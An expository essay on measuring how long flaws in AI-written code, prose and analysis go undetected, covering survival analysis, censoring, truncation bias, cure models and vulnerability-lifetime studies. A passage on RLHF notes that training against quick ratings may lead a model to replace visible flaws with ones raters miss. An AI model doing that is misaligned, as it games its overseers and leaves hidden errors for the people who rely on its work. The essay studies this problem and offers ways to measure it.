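# Measuring how long flaws in AI-generated work take to surface

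## What it means for a flaw to surface late

Most evaluations of AI systems score a piece of work once, when the system delivers it. The score reflects the errors that a test or a rater caught then. It doesn't measure how long the other errors will stay in the work or how much effort it would take to find them.

Suppose two AI systems prepare sales forecasts for the same company, and each makes a mistake in 10% of them. One system makes obvious mistakes, such as leaving out a quarter or giving a total in the wrong currency. Staff spot them within minutes and ask for a new forecast. The other system's mistakes are in how it adjusts for returned goods. The numbers look reasonable, and nobody questions them until the company has spent several months hiring people and ordering stock based on them. The second system's mistakes cost the company far more, although the two error rates are the same.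 A quick check at delivery would probably favour the second system, because the checker would miss most of its mistakes.

A *flaw* is anything in a piece of work that a fully informed expert with unlimited time would call an error. A *latent flaw* is one that nobody has noticed yet. *Detection time* is the time from delivery of the work until someone first identifies the flaw. *Inspection depth* is the amount and kind of checking the work gets, such as the minutes spent, tests run, sources opened or the checker's expertise.

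No such expert exists, but the definition needs one because otherwise a flaw would exist only once somebody found it, and there would be no delay to measure. Researchers use a careful audit instead. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, and has an independent auditor look for defects after the worker has finished, without knowing whether the worker used AI. An audit can miss defects that a deeper search would find, so its count is a minimum. Defects are also harder to define in some kinds of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, points out that defining them is fairly easy for code, but that reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper.

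Engineers drew similar distinctions long before language models. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues separated a fault (the cause, such as a wrong line of code) from the error it produces (a bad internal state) and from a failure (the moment when the system's service goes wrong). A fault lies dormant until some input activates it, and an error is latent until something signals its presence. The paper adds that how long a fault stays dormant varies a good deal with the fault and with how people use the system. The term "latent flaw" covers both dormant faults and undetected errors, since detection time depends only on whether somebody has noticed the flaw.

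### How depth changes what a checker finds

Lijo describes a thought experiment in which two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. One analyst reads the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Whether an analyst finds the flaws depends on how they check the draft as well as how long they spend. Someone who spent thirty-four minutes rereading only the draft might well have found nothing.

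To put numbers on this, Lijo treats checking as a search. If a defect is present, and the time it takes to find follows an exponential distribution with a mean of κ minutes, then the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ).

If κ is five minutes, the value Lijo uses for illustration, a checker has a 63% chance of finding the defect within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. A *detection curve* plots the share of flaws found against depth. The exponential shape holds only if a checker who has found nothing so far is as likely to succeed in the next minute as in the first.

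That assumption does not hold for a flaw that the checker cannot detect. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), if no measurement in use responds to a failure, the mean time to detection is infinite for as long as the measurements stay the same. The failure surfaces when someone adds a new monitor, downstream harm becomes visible, or a person audits the outputs directly. Of 36 verifiable public incidents in the paper's dataset, 53% had escaped both production monitoring and the operators' evaluations. The true share may be higher, since a failure that nobody has noticed cannot become a public incident.

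Depth also depends on what the checker expects to find. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs of nine figures each. When its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they understated the rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

### Introduction, harm, notice and repair

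Four moments matter in the history of a flaw: when a person or program introduces it, when it first does harm, when somebody notices it, and when somebody repairs it. These can be decades apart, and the harm may come before anyone notices the flaw, afterward, or never.

FFmpeg is a software library that nearly every major video service relies on. In 2003, the programmers who added the H.264 video format used the number 65,535 to mark positions that belonged to no slice of the picture. Real video divides a frame into a handful of slices, so no real slice had that number. A 2010 rewrite allowed a specially built frame with 65,536 slices to make the program write outside its own memory and crash. Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found the problem in 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call it a 16-year-old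 vulnerability, though it is 23 years old if dated from the original choice. They report no harm from it and doubt that an attacker could do much with it.

A flaw can also remain unrepaired long after someone notices it. When Carlini and colleagues published in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, partly because human experts were checking the most severe reports before anyone sent them on. Anthropic later reported that the model had found 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, including 6,202 of high or critical severity by the model's own estimate. These flaws were found because a new kind of checker became available, and for most of them the wait for a repair began only then.

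GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, tried to time the stages separately in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). It reported that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks. Developers then took 4.4 weeks to release a fix and another 10 weeks to send out an alert, and projects that applied the fix did so within about a week. If these figures are right, nearly all of the delay came before anyone noticed the vulnerability. GitHub acknowledges that 218 weeks is probably too long, because security notices often list every version up to a certain number as affected, and GitHub accepted those lists without checking them.

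Researchers choose which two moments to measure between according to their purpose. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, distinguishes the time a flaw spends in the source code before someone notices it from the time during which an attacker could exploit it. The exploitable period starts when the developers release the faulty version and ends for each user when they install the patch, which some users do long after the developers fix the flaw.

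Of the four moments, repair is the one that records usually preserve, because it changes the work on a specific date. Noticing may happen in a private message or in somebody's head, and harm may leave no trace that anyone connects with the flaw. So researchers start from the repair and work backwards. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, programmers who fix a bug can add a "Fixes:" tag that names the change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 such pairs and found an average of 2.1 years between the two changes. Despite the title, this is the time to repair, which can include time after someone has noticed the bug. For example, Qu describes a flaw that entered the kernel in January 2020. A maintainer noticed in January 2024 that the code skipped a necessary check and issued a partial fix, but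 the full repair came a year later, after a security researcher had found a way around the partial one.

Working backwards also misses many flaws. Only about 28% of the kernel changes that mention a fix carry the tag. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding tools, had scanned 46,831 security notices by late March 2026, but only 24% of them came with a fix to work back from. It had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. The researchers identify these by looking for a tool's signature on the change that introduced the flaw, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, as one of them explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The count therefore excludes flaws in AI-written code without a signature, as well as flaws that nobody has found yet. The detection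 time of an undiscovered flaw is known only to exceed the period of observation, which statisticians call censoring.

### Three clocks

The time a flaw takes to surface can be measured in calendar time, amount of use, or hours of checking. These measurements may be almost unrelated for the same flaw, so a detection time means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Its founder said that he had written none of its code and had left that to AI. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary users would and found a database key in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Exposing such a key is safe if the database has rules about who may see what, but this one had none, so anybody could read and change everything in it.

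In calendar time, this flaw lasted about three days, from the launch to Wiz's report at 22:06 UTC on January 31. That is an upper limit, because another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered it independently and may have done so earlier. Measured by use, it lasted through the registration of 1.5 million agents. Those agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, so the amount of use depends on whether one counts accounts or owners. Measured by time spent checking, it lasted a few minutes, but the checkers were specialists who had often seen keys exposed in that way. Wiz also published a timed log, which is rare. The repair took just under three hours and four rounds of fixes, because the researchers kept finding more vulnerabilities during the work.

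How long FFmpeg's flaw took to surface depends on whether we measure time, use or search effort. The flaw survived sixteen years and an enormous amount of use, including millions of randomly generated test videos. Ordinary use could hardly have exposed it, since ordinary video never comes near 65,536 slices. The search that found it took several hundred runs of the model, cost about $10,000, and also found other vulnerabilities.

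A long calendar time can mean that a flaw is hard to find, or that nobody looked in the right place. Qu describes a memory leak that stayed in the Linux kernel from August 2006 to August 2025. Running a certain test script in a loop reproduces the leak in about twenty minutes, but nobody did this for nineteen years. The twenty minutes doesn't include the time needed to work out which script to run. Carlini and colleagues give the same caution about a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they couldn't have known beforehand which of a thousand runs would succeed, and the thousand together cost almost $20,000. A fair count of checking time therefore includes the searches that found nothing.

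In the 1970s, software engineers faced the question of which clock to measure failures by. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recounts how John Musa based a model of software failures on execution time, the time a program spends running, rather than calendar time. A program that sits idle for a year has not been shown to be reliable. Converting one clock into another is harder. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) measures time in individual user tasks and considers treating one test case as equal to one task. But testers choose cases that are likely to fail, while users mostly repeat similar actions, so a test case should count for more than one task, though the paper leaves open how much more.

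### What common evaluations record

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software through a *pull request*, a bundle of edits that others can read, test and comment on. If the project's maintainers accept it, they merge it into the code. AI agents now open pull requests too. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a finding that about 29% of GitHub repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

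Evaluators usually judge code by whether it passes a set of tests and whether the maintainers merge it. For prose and conversation, they often show people two answers and count which one they prefer. Each of these methods checks the work to one fixed depth. A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, a vote depends on how long the voter chose to read, and a merge depends on how much time the maintainer had for review. Each method therefore gives at most one point on the detection curve. The height of that point is also uncertain, because evaluators know how many flaws they found but not how many there were.

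The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, is unusual in stating a time limit for its evaluators. They were to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project, or 30 when comparing two AI deliverables. According to *Remote Labor Index* (2025), this was enough because agents at the time often made glaring errors, but evaluators would need longer as the agents' work improved. If the limit stays at 20 minutes while the errors become subtler, evaluators will miss more of them and scores will rise faster than quality.

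Fixed-depth checks also shape the systems themselves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they approve of. Since people are slow and expensive, developers generally train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings, and use its predictions in place of most human judgments. This process does not penalize errors that raters overlook. Training may therefore raise the approval score either by removing flaws or by replacing visible flaws with ones that raters do not see.

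Time to discovery would help to tell these apart, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that AI companies report it. Companies would randomly sample AI-written pull requests and analyses, note what review each had received, and record whether a defect was found during review, after review or only in production. The paper rates the feasibility of this as low to moderate, and warns that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones. It leaves open how to estimate the delay before many of the flaws have been found. The answer determines how much anyone can say about the delays in AI-written code, prose and analysis, and about whether training against quick judgments lengthens them.

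## Estimating detection time while many flaws are still unfound

A hospital that wants to know how long patients live after an operation can't wait until they have all died. Statisticians developed *survival analysis* to estimate the time until an event when many subjects have not had the event yet. For flaws, the event is detection, so a flaw "survives" until someone notices it.

Leaving out unfound flaws removes the slowest cases, and counting them as found on the last day of the study makes their times too short. Survival analysis instead treats them as censored. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, explains that a censored item contributes the time researchers watched it without seeing the event, but does not count as an event.

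### Survival curves

The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that a flaw's detection time is longer than t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The *hazard* h(t) is the rate at which people find flaws at time t, among the flaws still unfound at that moment. If six flaws remain at the start of a month and someone finds one of them, the hazard for that month is about one in six. The two quantities determine each other:

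S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If the hazard is constant at 1/24 per month, then S(t) = e^(−t/24), and detection times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months. Detection time can also be measured as time spent checking. If a checker gives up on a document after 20 minutes without finding its flaw, the flaw's detection time is censored at 20 minutes.

The usual way to estimate S(t) without assuming a shape for it is the *Kaplan-Meier estimator*. At each time t_k when someone finds a flaw, let n_k be the number of flaws that were still unfound and under observation just before, and d_k the number found then. The estimate multiplies together the shares that escaped each time:

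Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − d_k/n_k), over all t_k ≤ t.

Suppose researchers plant ten flaws and follow them for 12 months. People find five of them, at months 1, 2, 2, 5 and 8. One drops out unfound at month 3 and another at month 6, perhaps because their projects leave the study, and three are still unfound at the end.

| Month | Event | Unfound and followed just before | Share escaping | S(t) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
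| 1 | one found | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | two found | 9 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 3 | one drops out | 7 | | 0.70 |
| 5 | one found | 6 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 6 | one drops out | 5 | | 0.58 |
| 8 | one found | 4 | 3/4 | 0.44 |
| 12 | study ends | 3 | | 0.44 |

The median detection time is 8 months, when S(t) first falls below one half. The median of the five found flaws alone is 2 months. Calculating the mean would require guessing how long the last three flaws would have taken to surface. The curve is also very rough because it is based on only ten flaws. The 95% confidence interval around its final value of 0.44 runs from about 0.12 to 0.73.

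Flaws that leave the study before anyone finds them are counted as unfound up to the time they leave. This is fair only if people would have gone on finding them at the same rate as the flaws that remained. A company that withdraws its most troubled projects from a study would break that assumption.

Field studies also have trouble dating when a flaw was introduced. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) followed faults through successive versions of the Linux kernel, and some were already present in the first version it examined. The choice of how to handle those faults changed the estimated lifetimes by up to about a year. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies the Kaplan-Meier formula to the time until developers fix a vulnerability, and it also treats its introduction dates as approximate.

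### Comparing two kinds of work

To find out whether flaws in AI-written code surface more slowly than flaws in human code, researchers usually fit a *Cox model*:

h(t) = h₀(t) · e^(βx),

where x is 1 for AI-written code and 0 for human code. The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape. The *hazard ratio* is e^β. If it is 0.5, people are finding the remaining flaws in AI-written code at half the rate at which they find those in human code. The survival curve for the AI-written code is then the human curve raised to the power 0.5, so when 44% of the human flaws are still unfound, 66% of the AI ones are.

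The method estimates β from the order of the discoveries. Suppose three AI flaws and three human flaws remain when someone finds one of the six. With a hazard ratio of 0.5, the chance that it is an AI flaw is 1.5/(1.5 + 3), or one in three. The fitting program multiplies these chances over all the discoveries and picks the β that makes the observed sequence most likely. The baseline hazard cancels out at every step, so nobody has to specify it.

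A single ratio makes sense only if it stays roughly constant over time. If people find AI flaws faster than human ones in the first month and slower after that, the overall ratio could be near 1 and hide both differences. The standard margin of error also relies on flaws being independent, but flaws in one project often surface together, when someone examines it. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* addresses a similar problem, because one vulnerability can appear in several maintained versions of the kernel. It calculates uncertainty by resampling whole vulnerabilities rather than single records.

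### Flaws that disappear before anyone finds them

Suppose the two dropouts in the ten-flaw example were in files that developers deleted, so nobody will ever find them in use. Statisticians call deletion a *competing event* because it prevents the event of interest, in this case finding the flaw.

The Kaplan-Meier calculation can still be done, but it now estimates the share of flaws people would have found if nobody ever deleted a file, which is 56% by month 8. People actually found five of the ten flaws, or 50%. Another 20% disappeared when their files were deleted, and 30% remain unfound. The 50% is the *cumulative incidence* of detection, the share of all the original flaws found by a given time.

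A Cox regression model drops a flaw from the count when it is deleted, so the discovery at month 8 is one out of four. A *Fine-Gray model* keeps the two deleted flaws in the count, which makes it one out of six. The Cox model is better for studying how hard flaws are to find, and the Fine-Gray model is better for estimating how many flaws people will eventually find. If developers throw away AI-written code sooner than human-written code, fewer of its flaws will ever surface, even if those flaws are no harder to find.

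Deletion is common enough to matter. In Gurov's sample of code from 120 projects, about a quarter of all lines disappeared with their whole file or in a deletion of more than twenty lines.

*No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) gives a medical example of how this misleads. Among 1,406 leukemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. When the analysis treated those deaths as ordinary censoring, patients over 30 seemed somewhat more likely to be cured. More plausibly, more of them had died before they could relapse. Similarly, short-lived code can look clean because nobody kept it long enough to find its flaws.

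### Why young work seems to reveal its flaws quickly

In the ten-flaw example, the researchers knew about the unfound flaws because they had planted them. A study of real software usually starts from a list of known flaws, so the unfound ones are missing from the data. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, call such data *right-truncated*, meaning that a case can enter the sample only if its event happened before the cut-off date. Their review shows that this biases the sample towards short times, most strongly for cases that began recently.

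The effect can be very large. Suppose detection times are exponential with a mean of 24 months, for AI-written and human code alike. A researcher takes AI-written code that is 6 months old and human code that is 60 months old, and looks up every flaw found so far. The average detection time among flaws found within c months, when the true mean is m, is

m − c/(e^(c/m) − 1).

This comes to 2.9 months for the AI flaws and 18.6 months for the human ones, although flaws take equally long to surface in both kinds of code. The difference comes from the age of the code, so it isn't evidence that AI mistakes are easy to spot or that AI-written code breaks sooner. The AI code would also seem to have fewer flaws, because people have found only 22% of its flaws so far, compared with 92% of those in the human code.

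The 2.9-month average is almost no help in estimating the true mean. When the observation period is short, discoveries are spread almost evenly across it, so their average time is close to half its length. If the true mean were 240 months instead of 24, the average would rise by only three or four days.

Field data don't show how many flaws are still unfound. If they did, the researcher could calculate the average detection time correctly. Out of 1,000 flaws in the AI-written code, people would have found about 221 within six months, and those would have taken a combined 636 months to find. The other 779 would have gone unnoticed for six months each, or 4,673 months together. Dividing the total of 5,309 months by the 221 discoveries gives 24 months, the correct average.

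Qu's figures for the Linux kernel have this pattern. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average before developers fixed them, and those from 2022 lasted 0.8 years. Qu points out that a bug from 2022 cannot yet have a ten-year lifetime, and considers it fairer to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. That comparison is also biased, though less so, because the 69% is a share of the bugs fixed so far and will fall as more bugs from 2022 turn up. With the 24-month mean used above, truncation alone would raise the share from 39% to about 48%. The 0% is also hard to believe. Quick repairs of bugs from 2010 are probably missing from the data because few developers used the "Fixes:" tag at the time. Some of the improvement may be real, since Qu notes that automated bug-finding tools got much better over the period, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

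A fairer comparison uses AI and human work written in the same months, so that people have had the same time and tools to find flaws in both. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed AI-written and human lines of code in 182 projects. Because the AI-written lines were younger on average, they repeated their survival comparison using only the period from August 2025 to May 2026, when both kinds were common. The gap at 90, 180 and 270 days matched the gap in the full data. Such a check removes the effect of age, but it doesn't show what happens to either kind of code after the first year.

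### How epidemiologists correct for delays

Epidemiologists developed many of the methods for truncated data during the AIDS epidemic. Seaman and colleagues recount that many people learned they had HIV only when they developed AIDS, so a sample of known infections over-represented those that had progressed quickly. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* handles the same bias in reports of drug side effects, which include only patients who have already had the reaction.

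Correcting for cases not yet observed can make a practical difference. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimated how long people with COVID-19 took to develop symptoms, from 65 cases in Wuhan known by January 20, 2020. The mean was 3.49 days uncorrected and 4.69 days corrected, which was close to the corrected estimate of 4.84 days from data up to February 9. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, note that the uncorrected figure would have suggested a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14. They add that the uncorrected mean can be up to 50% too low when an epidemic is growing fast and delays are long, because most cases are recent. The amount of AI-written code has also grown fast, and most of it is recent.

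One method runs the Kaplan-Meier calculation backwards, from the longest delay to the shortest. Suppose that, in code at least 12 months old, people found 40 flaws within 12 months, two of them in the twelfth month. Then the chance that a flaw found within 12 months surfaced before the twelfth is 38/40. For the eleventh month, the calculation can also use code that is only 11 months old, and each earlier month adds younger code in the same way. Multiplying these shares gives the detection curve for flaws found within the observation period. According to Seaman and colleagues, the data alone cannot determine what proportion of all cases have delays longer than that period. The method may show that half of the flaws found in the first year surfaced within three months, but it cannot show whether people found 90% or 9% of all the flaws in that year.

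Health agencies have another method for estimating how many cases they will eventually count. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses past data to work out what share of cases is normally reported within a given time. If an agency has received 4 reports for a certain day, and 40% normally arrive this early, it should expect 4/0.40 = 10 in total. The same calculation would work for flaws if researchers knew what share normally surfaces within six months. Hospital reports are complete after some weeks or months, so epidemiologists can learn the share from older data and check it later. Kernel bugs can go unfound for twenty years, and AI-written code has no history of that length. Borrowing the share from human code would assume that AI flaws surface at the same speed, which is what the study is meant to test.

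Even a perfect correction for delay recovers only the cases that someone will eventually report. Xiang and Zhu (2026), in *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts*, treat estimating the outbreaks that nobody ever reports as a separate task. In one of their simulations, they deleted a quarter of the outbreaks before the reporting stage, and no method could recover those from the database. Later reports can be used to check estimates of reporting delay, but they never include outbreaks that went unrecorded.

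### No flaw, or none found

After a year, a file with no flaw and a file with an unfound flaw both have no reports. Suppose people report flaws in 100 of 1,000 files, and then the reports stop. The reports alone are equally consistent with 100 flawed files, all of them found, and with 500 flawed files, 400 of which nobody will ever find.

Statisticians can allow for flaws that nobody will ever find by adding a *never-detected fraction* π. In medicine this is a *cure model*, and π is the share of patients who will never relapse. The survival curve becomes

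S(t) = π + (1 − π) · S_d(t),

where S_d(t) is the curve for flaws that someone will eventually find. The curve levels off at π instead of falling to zero. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that the plateau estimates π only if the study has run long enough for the curve to stay level afterwards.

That point is hard to recognize. Putter and Andersen simulated data in which every subject would eventually have the event, but the hazard rose and fell in waves. The survival curves flattened at 55–60%, and standard tests indicated that the plateau was real and the follow-up long enough. When they extended the follow-up, the curves dropped and flattened again at about 25%. Software flaws may well surface in waves too, since a new tool can expose problems that people have missed for years, as Claude Mythos Preview did with FFmpeg. Putter and Andersen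 advise reporting what share of subjects had each event by a given time, rather than guessing what share will never have it, and this seems right for flaws as well.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, show how far such guesses can diverge. They took 20 software projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and collected 2,457 bugs that were present then and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They tried three curves to estimate how many bugs the maintainers would eventually fix, measuring time by the number of bug-fixing changes because the pace of work varied so much. When fitted to the first half of each project's changes, all three curves came fairly close, predicting 928, 957 and 1,008 fixes in the second half, against an actual 1,049. But when fitted to the whole period, they gave eventual totals of 13,030, 15,089 and 747,859.

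The best-fitting curve had the largest total. Under that curve, half of the bugs would still be unfixed after about six million bug-fixing changes, which would take the average project some 40,000 years. A curve that ended with the study period would have fitted just as well and implied no further fixes. The predictions for ten years were much closer together, between about 7,200 and 9,400.

These are numbers of fixes, and the projects contained many other bugs. AI agents searching the same code reported thousands of bugs that were not among the 2,457. A panel of AI models, whose verdicts mostly agreed with a human grader's, judged 84% of a sample of these reports to be real bugs. Code with no bug reports may therefore still contain bugs.

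To measure the never-detected fraction, researchers need some flaws that they know about independently of whether users find them. They can plant them, as in the ten-flaw example. Planted flaws can also provide an estimate of the natural ones. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes the Mills model, in which the estimated number of natural flaws is

N = S · n/v,

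where S is the number planted, v the number of planted flaws found and n the number of natural flaws found. If checkers find 30 of 50 planted flaws and 12 natural ones, the estimate is 20 natural flaws, of which 8 are still unfound.

As *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out, this method assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. If checkers were only half as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one, there would be 40 natural flaws, 28 of them still unfound. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The reviewers found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak had to make harder ones by deleting information from the papers. In the final version, the best system caught 71 errors, and every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions. So the person who plants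 the flaws largely determines how hard they are to find, and nobody knows how similar Litvak's errors are to natural ones.

The other option is to audit a random sample of real work as thoroughly as possible and compare the results with what users had already reported. Suppose auditors examine 200 AI-written reports delivered a year ago and find 50 flaws, of which users had reported 20. Then about 40% of the flaws surfaced within a year, and the other 60% are counted even if users would never have found them. Auditing reports of different ages would give several points on the survival curve without waiting years. The audit has to be deep enough, because if the auditors miss the same flaws as the users, the estimated share that surfaced will be too high.

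## Why the flaws that pass a check take longer to find

Auditors and users tend to miss the same flaws because some flaws are harder to find than others. Any check catches mostly the easy ones, so the flaws that remain take longer to find, on average, than those in the original set, even though no single flaw has become harder to find.

We can assign each flaw a *detection rate* r, the rate per hour at which checking would find it. As in Lijo's model, the flaw survives t hours of checking with probability e^(−rt) and takes 1/r hours to find on average, if the checker doesn't tire or change method.

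Suppose a long report contains 100 flaws. Eighty are obvious, and each takes 1 hour to find on average (a rate of 1 per hour). The other 20 are subtle, and each takes 20 hours on average (a rate of 0.05 per hour).

| Hours of checking | Obvious flaws left | Subtle flaws left | Total left | Mean further hours to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 29 | 19 | 48 | 8.5 |
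| 2 | 11 | 18 | 29 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 17 | 21 | 16.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 19.7 |

Three hours of checking remove 79 of the 100 flaws, and the average time needed to find each remaining flaw more than triples. The average rises because subtle flaws make up 81% of them, up from 20% at the start. The checker finds about 52 flaws in the first hour and three in the fourth.

The checked report is better than the original, although its flaws take longer to find. But a long average detection time can also be a bad sign. A report with 19 obvious flaws and 81 subtle ones would have the same average of 16.4 hours, yet after ten more hours of checking, about 49 of its flaws would still be unfound, compared with 10 in the checked report. An average detection time therefore means little without the number of flaws. A long average is ambiguous in the same way when developers train a model on quick ratings.

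### When detection rates vary continuously

Real flaws don't fall into two neat groups. A common way to describe a whole range of rates is the *gamma distribution*, in which the density of flaws with rate r is proportional to r^(a−1) · e^(−br). The shape a controls how many flaws have rates near zero, and the average rate is a/b. Averaging e^(−rt) over all the flaws gives the survival curve and the hazard:

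S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a and h(t) = a/(b + t).

A flaw with rate r survives t hours of checking with probability e^(−rt). Multiplying the density by this probability gives a result proportional to r^(a−1) · e^(−(b+t)r), which is another gamma distribution with the same shape and with b + t in place of b. The average rate among the surviving flaws therefore falls from a/b to a/(b + t).

With a = 2 and b = 3 hours, the first three hours of checking find 75% of the flaws, but the next three find only 56% of those that remain. After t hours of checking, the mean further time to find a remaining flaw is (b + t)/(a − 1), which doubles from 3 hours at the start to 6 hours after three hours of checking. If a is 1 or less, so many flaws have rates near zero that the mean is infinite. The median is still finite, which is one more reason to prefer it to the mean.

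A falling hazard doesn't prove that some flaws are harder to find than others, because a checker who gets tired could produce the same curve even if every flaw were equally hard to find. To separate the two explanations, researchers can give the same planted flaws to several fresh checkers. If they all miss the same ones, as the AI reviewers in Litvak's test missed the same seven omissions, some flaws probably are harder to find.

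### How failure rates fall with testing

In 1984, Adams published measurements of this effect from the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. He modelled each defect as causing problems at random while the program runs, at its own rate. Most of the benefit of fixing defects in advance came from a small number with high rates, which customers met early in the code's life. After the code had been used for some hundreds of months, a typical customer did better to install a fix only after the defect had caused trouble, because fixes can introduce new errors.

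Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why a large program's failure rate falls much more slowly than the chance that a single bug survives testing. That chance falls exponentially, while the failure rate falls roughly as k/t after t tests, where k is a constant.

Part of the explanation is that early tests have probably removed the bugs that affect many tests, and the bugs that affect very few rarely cause a failure. A bug that affects a share r of tests contributes r · e^(−rt) to the program's failure rate after t tests. This contribution is largest when r = 1/t, where it is about 0.37/t. A program that started with 100 bugs therefore cannot have a failure rate above 37/t, whatever share of tests each bug affects.

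Brady and colleagues argue that bugs in large programs cause failures at such widely varying rates that the overall failure rate after t tests follows k/t for most of the period that matters. Developers must then double the number of tests to halve the failure rate, and they find about 0.69k bugs with each doubling. If k is 20, they find 14 bugs between the 1,000th test and the 2,000th, and another 14 between the 10,000th and the 20,000th. In the gamma model, this corresponds to a very small a, with a great many bugs that almost never cause a failure.

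The result depends on several assumptions. The tests must be random and come from the same distribution throughout. Developers must trace each failure to its cause and remove it without adding new bugs, although according to the paper a similar analysis works if each failure removes only 0.85 of a bug on average. The number of tests must also be much larger than the original number of bugs and much smaller than the number of possible inputs. According to Brady and colleagues, Adams's measurements fit the predicted spread of rates well at the low end, but at the high end the number of bugs falls off more steeply than predicted. The claim that real programs follow k/t depends on that wide spread of rates, so it is less certain than the upper limit on the failure rate.

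The random-testing assumption matters most for detection time. Brady and colleagues describe a common experience among developers. A testing team improves a program quickly and then finds very little, but another tester then finds several important bugs almost at once. Those bugs had low detection rates under the first team's tests and high ones under the new tester's. A detection rate therefore depends on both the flaw and the way of searching, and a change in how people use the software can expose bugs that years of testing missed.

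### How long vulnerabilities last in human-written software

Security flaws are a good test of the model because public lists record them and software archives keep the date of every change. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated the lifetimes of 5,436 flaws in eleven open-source projects, from the change that introduced each flaw to the one that fixed it. The flaws came from the main public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Where nobody had traced the original change, they averaged the dates of the lines of code around the fix. This method can be wrong by years for a single flaw, but across 1,171 flaws with known origins, the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long.

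The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, about four years, and the median was 1,078 days. The mean varied by project, from 758 days in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, to 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. In another large study, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the vulnerabilities remained unfixed for more than a year.

As Alexopoulos and colleagues note, bugs that developers fix before the next release often never receive a CVE number, so the CVE list mainly contains flaws that got past testing and review. This may help explain why Linux kernel CVEs in their sample lasted 4.7 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for the kernel bugs of all kinds that Qu collected. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods to date flaws, so this selection effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

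The distribution of lifetimes is a more direct test. If every flaw had the same detection rate, lifetimes would follow an exponential distribution. A mix of rates should produce more short lifetimes and more very long ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted lifetimes up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of their data. They also found that no type of programming error lasted significantly longer than the others within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. They concluded that the vulnerabilities in a project seem to be equally hard to find and surface in random order.

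This is evidence against the selection effect, but it's weaker than it looks. A flaw can't be older than its code, so the data lack the very long lifetimes that would reveal a mix of rates. The median of an exponential distribution is 69% of its mean, but the median lifetime was 96% of the mean in the encryption library OpenSSL and higher than the mean in Tcpdump. So the good overall fit comes partly from combining projects whose curves differ. The comparison of error types is also indirect, because two errors of the same type can differ enormously in how often they're triggered.

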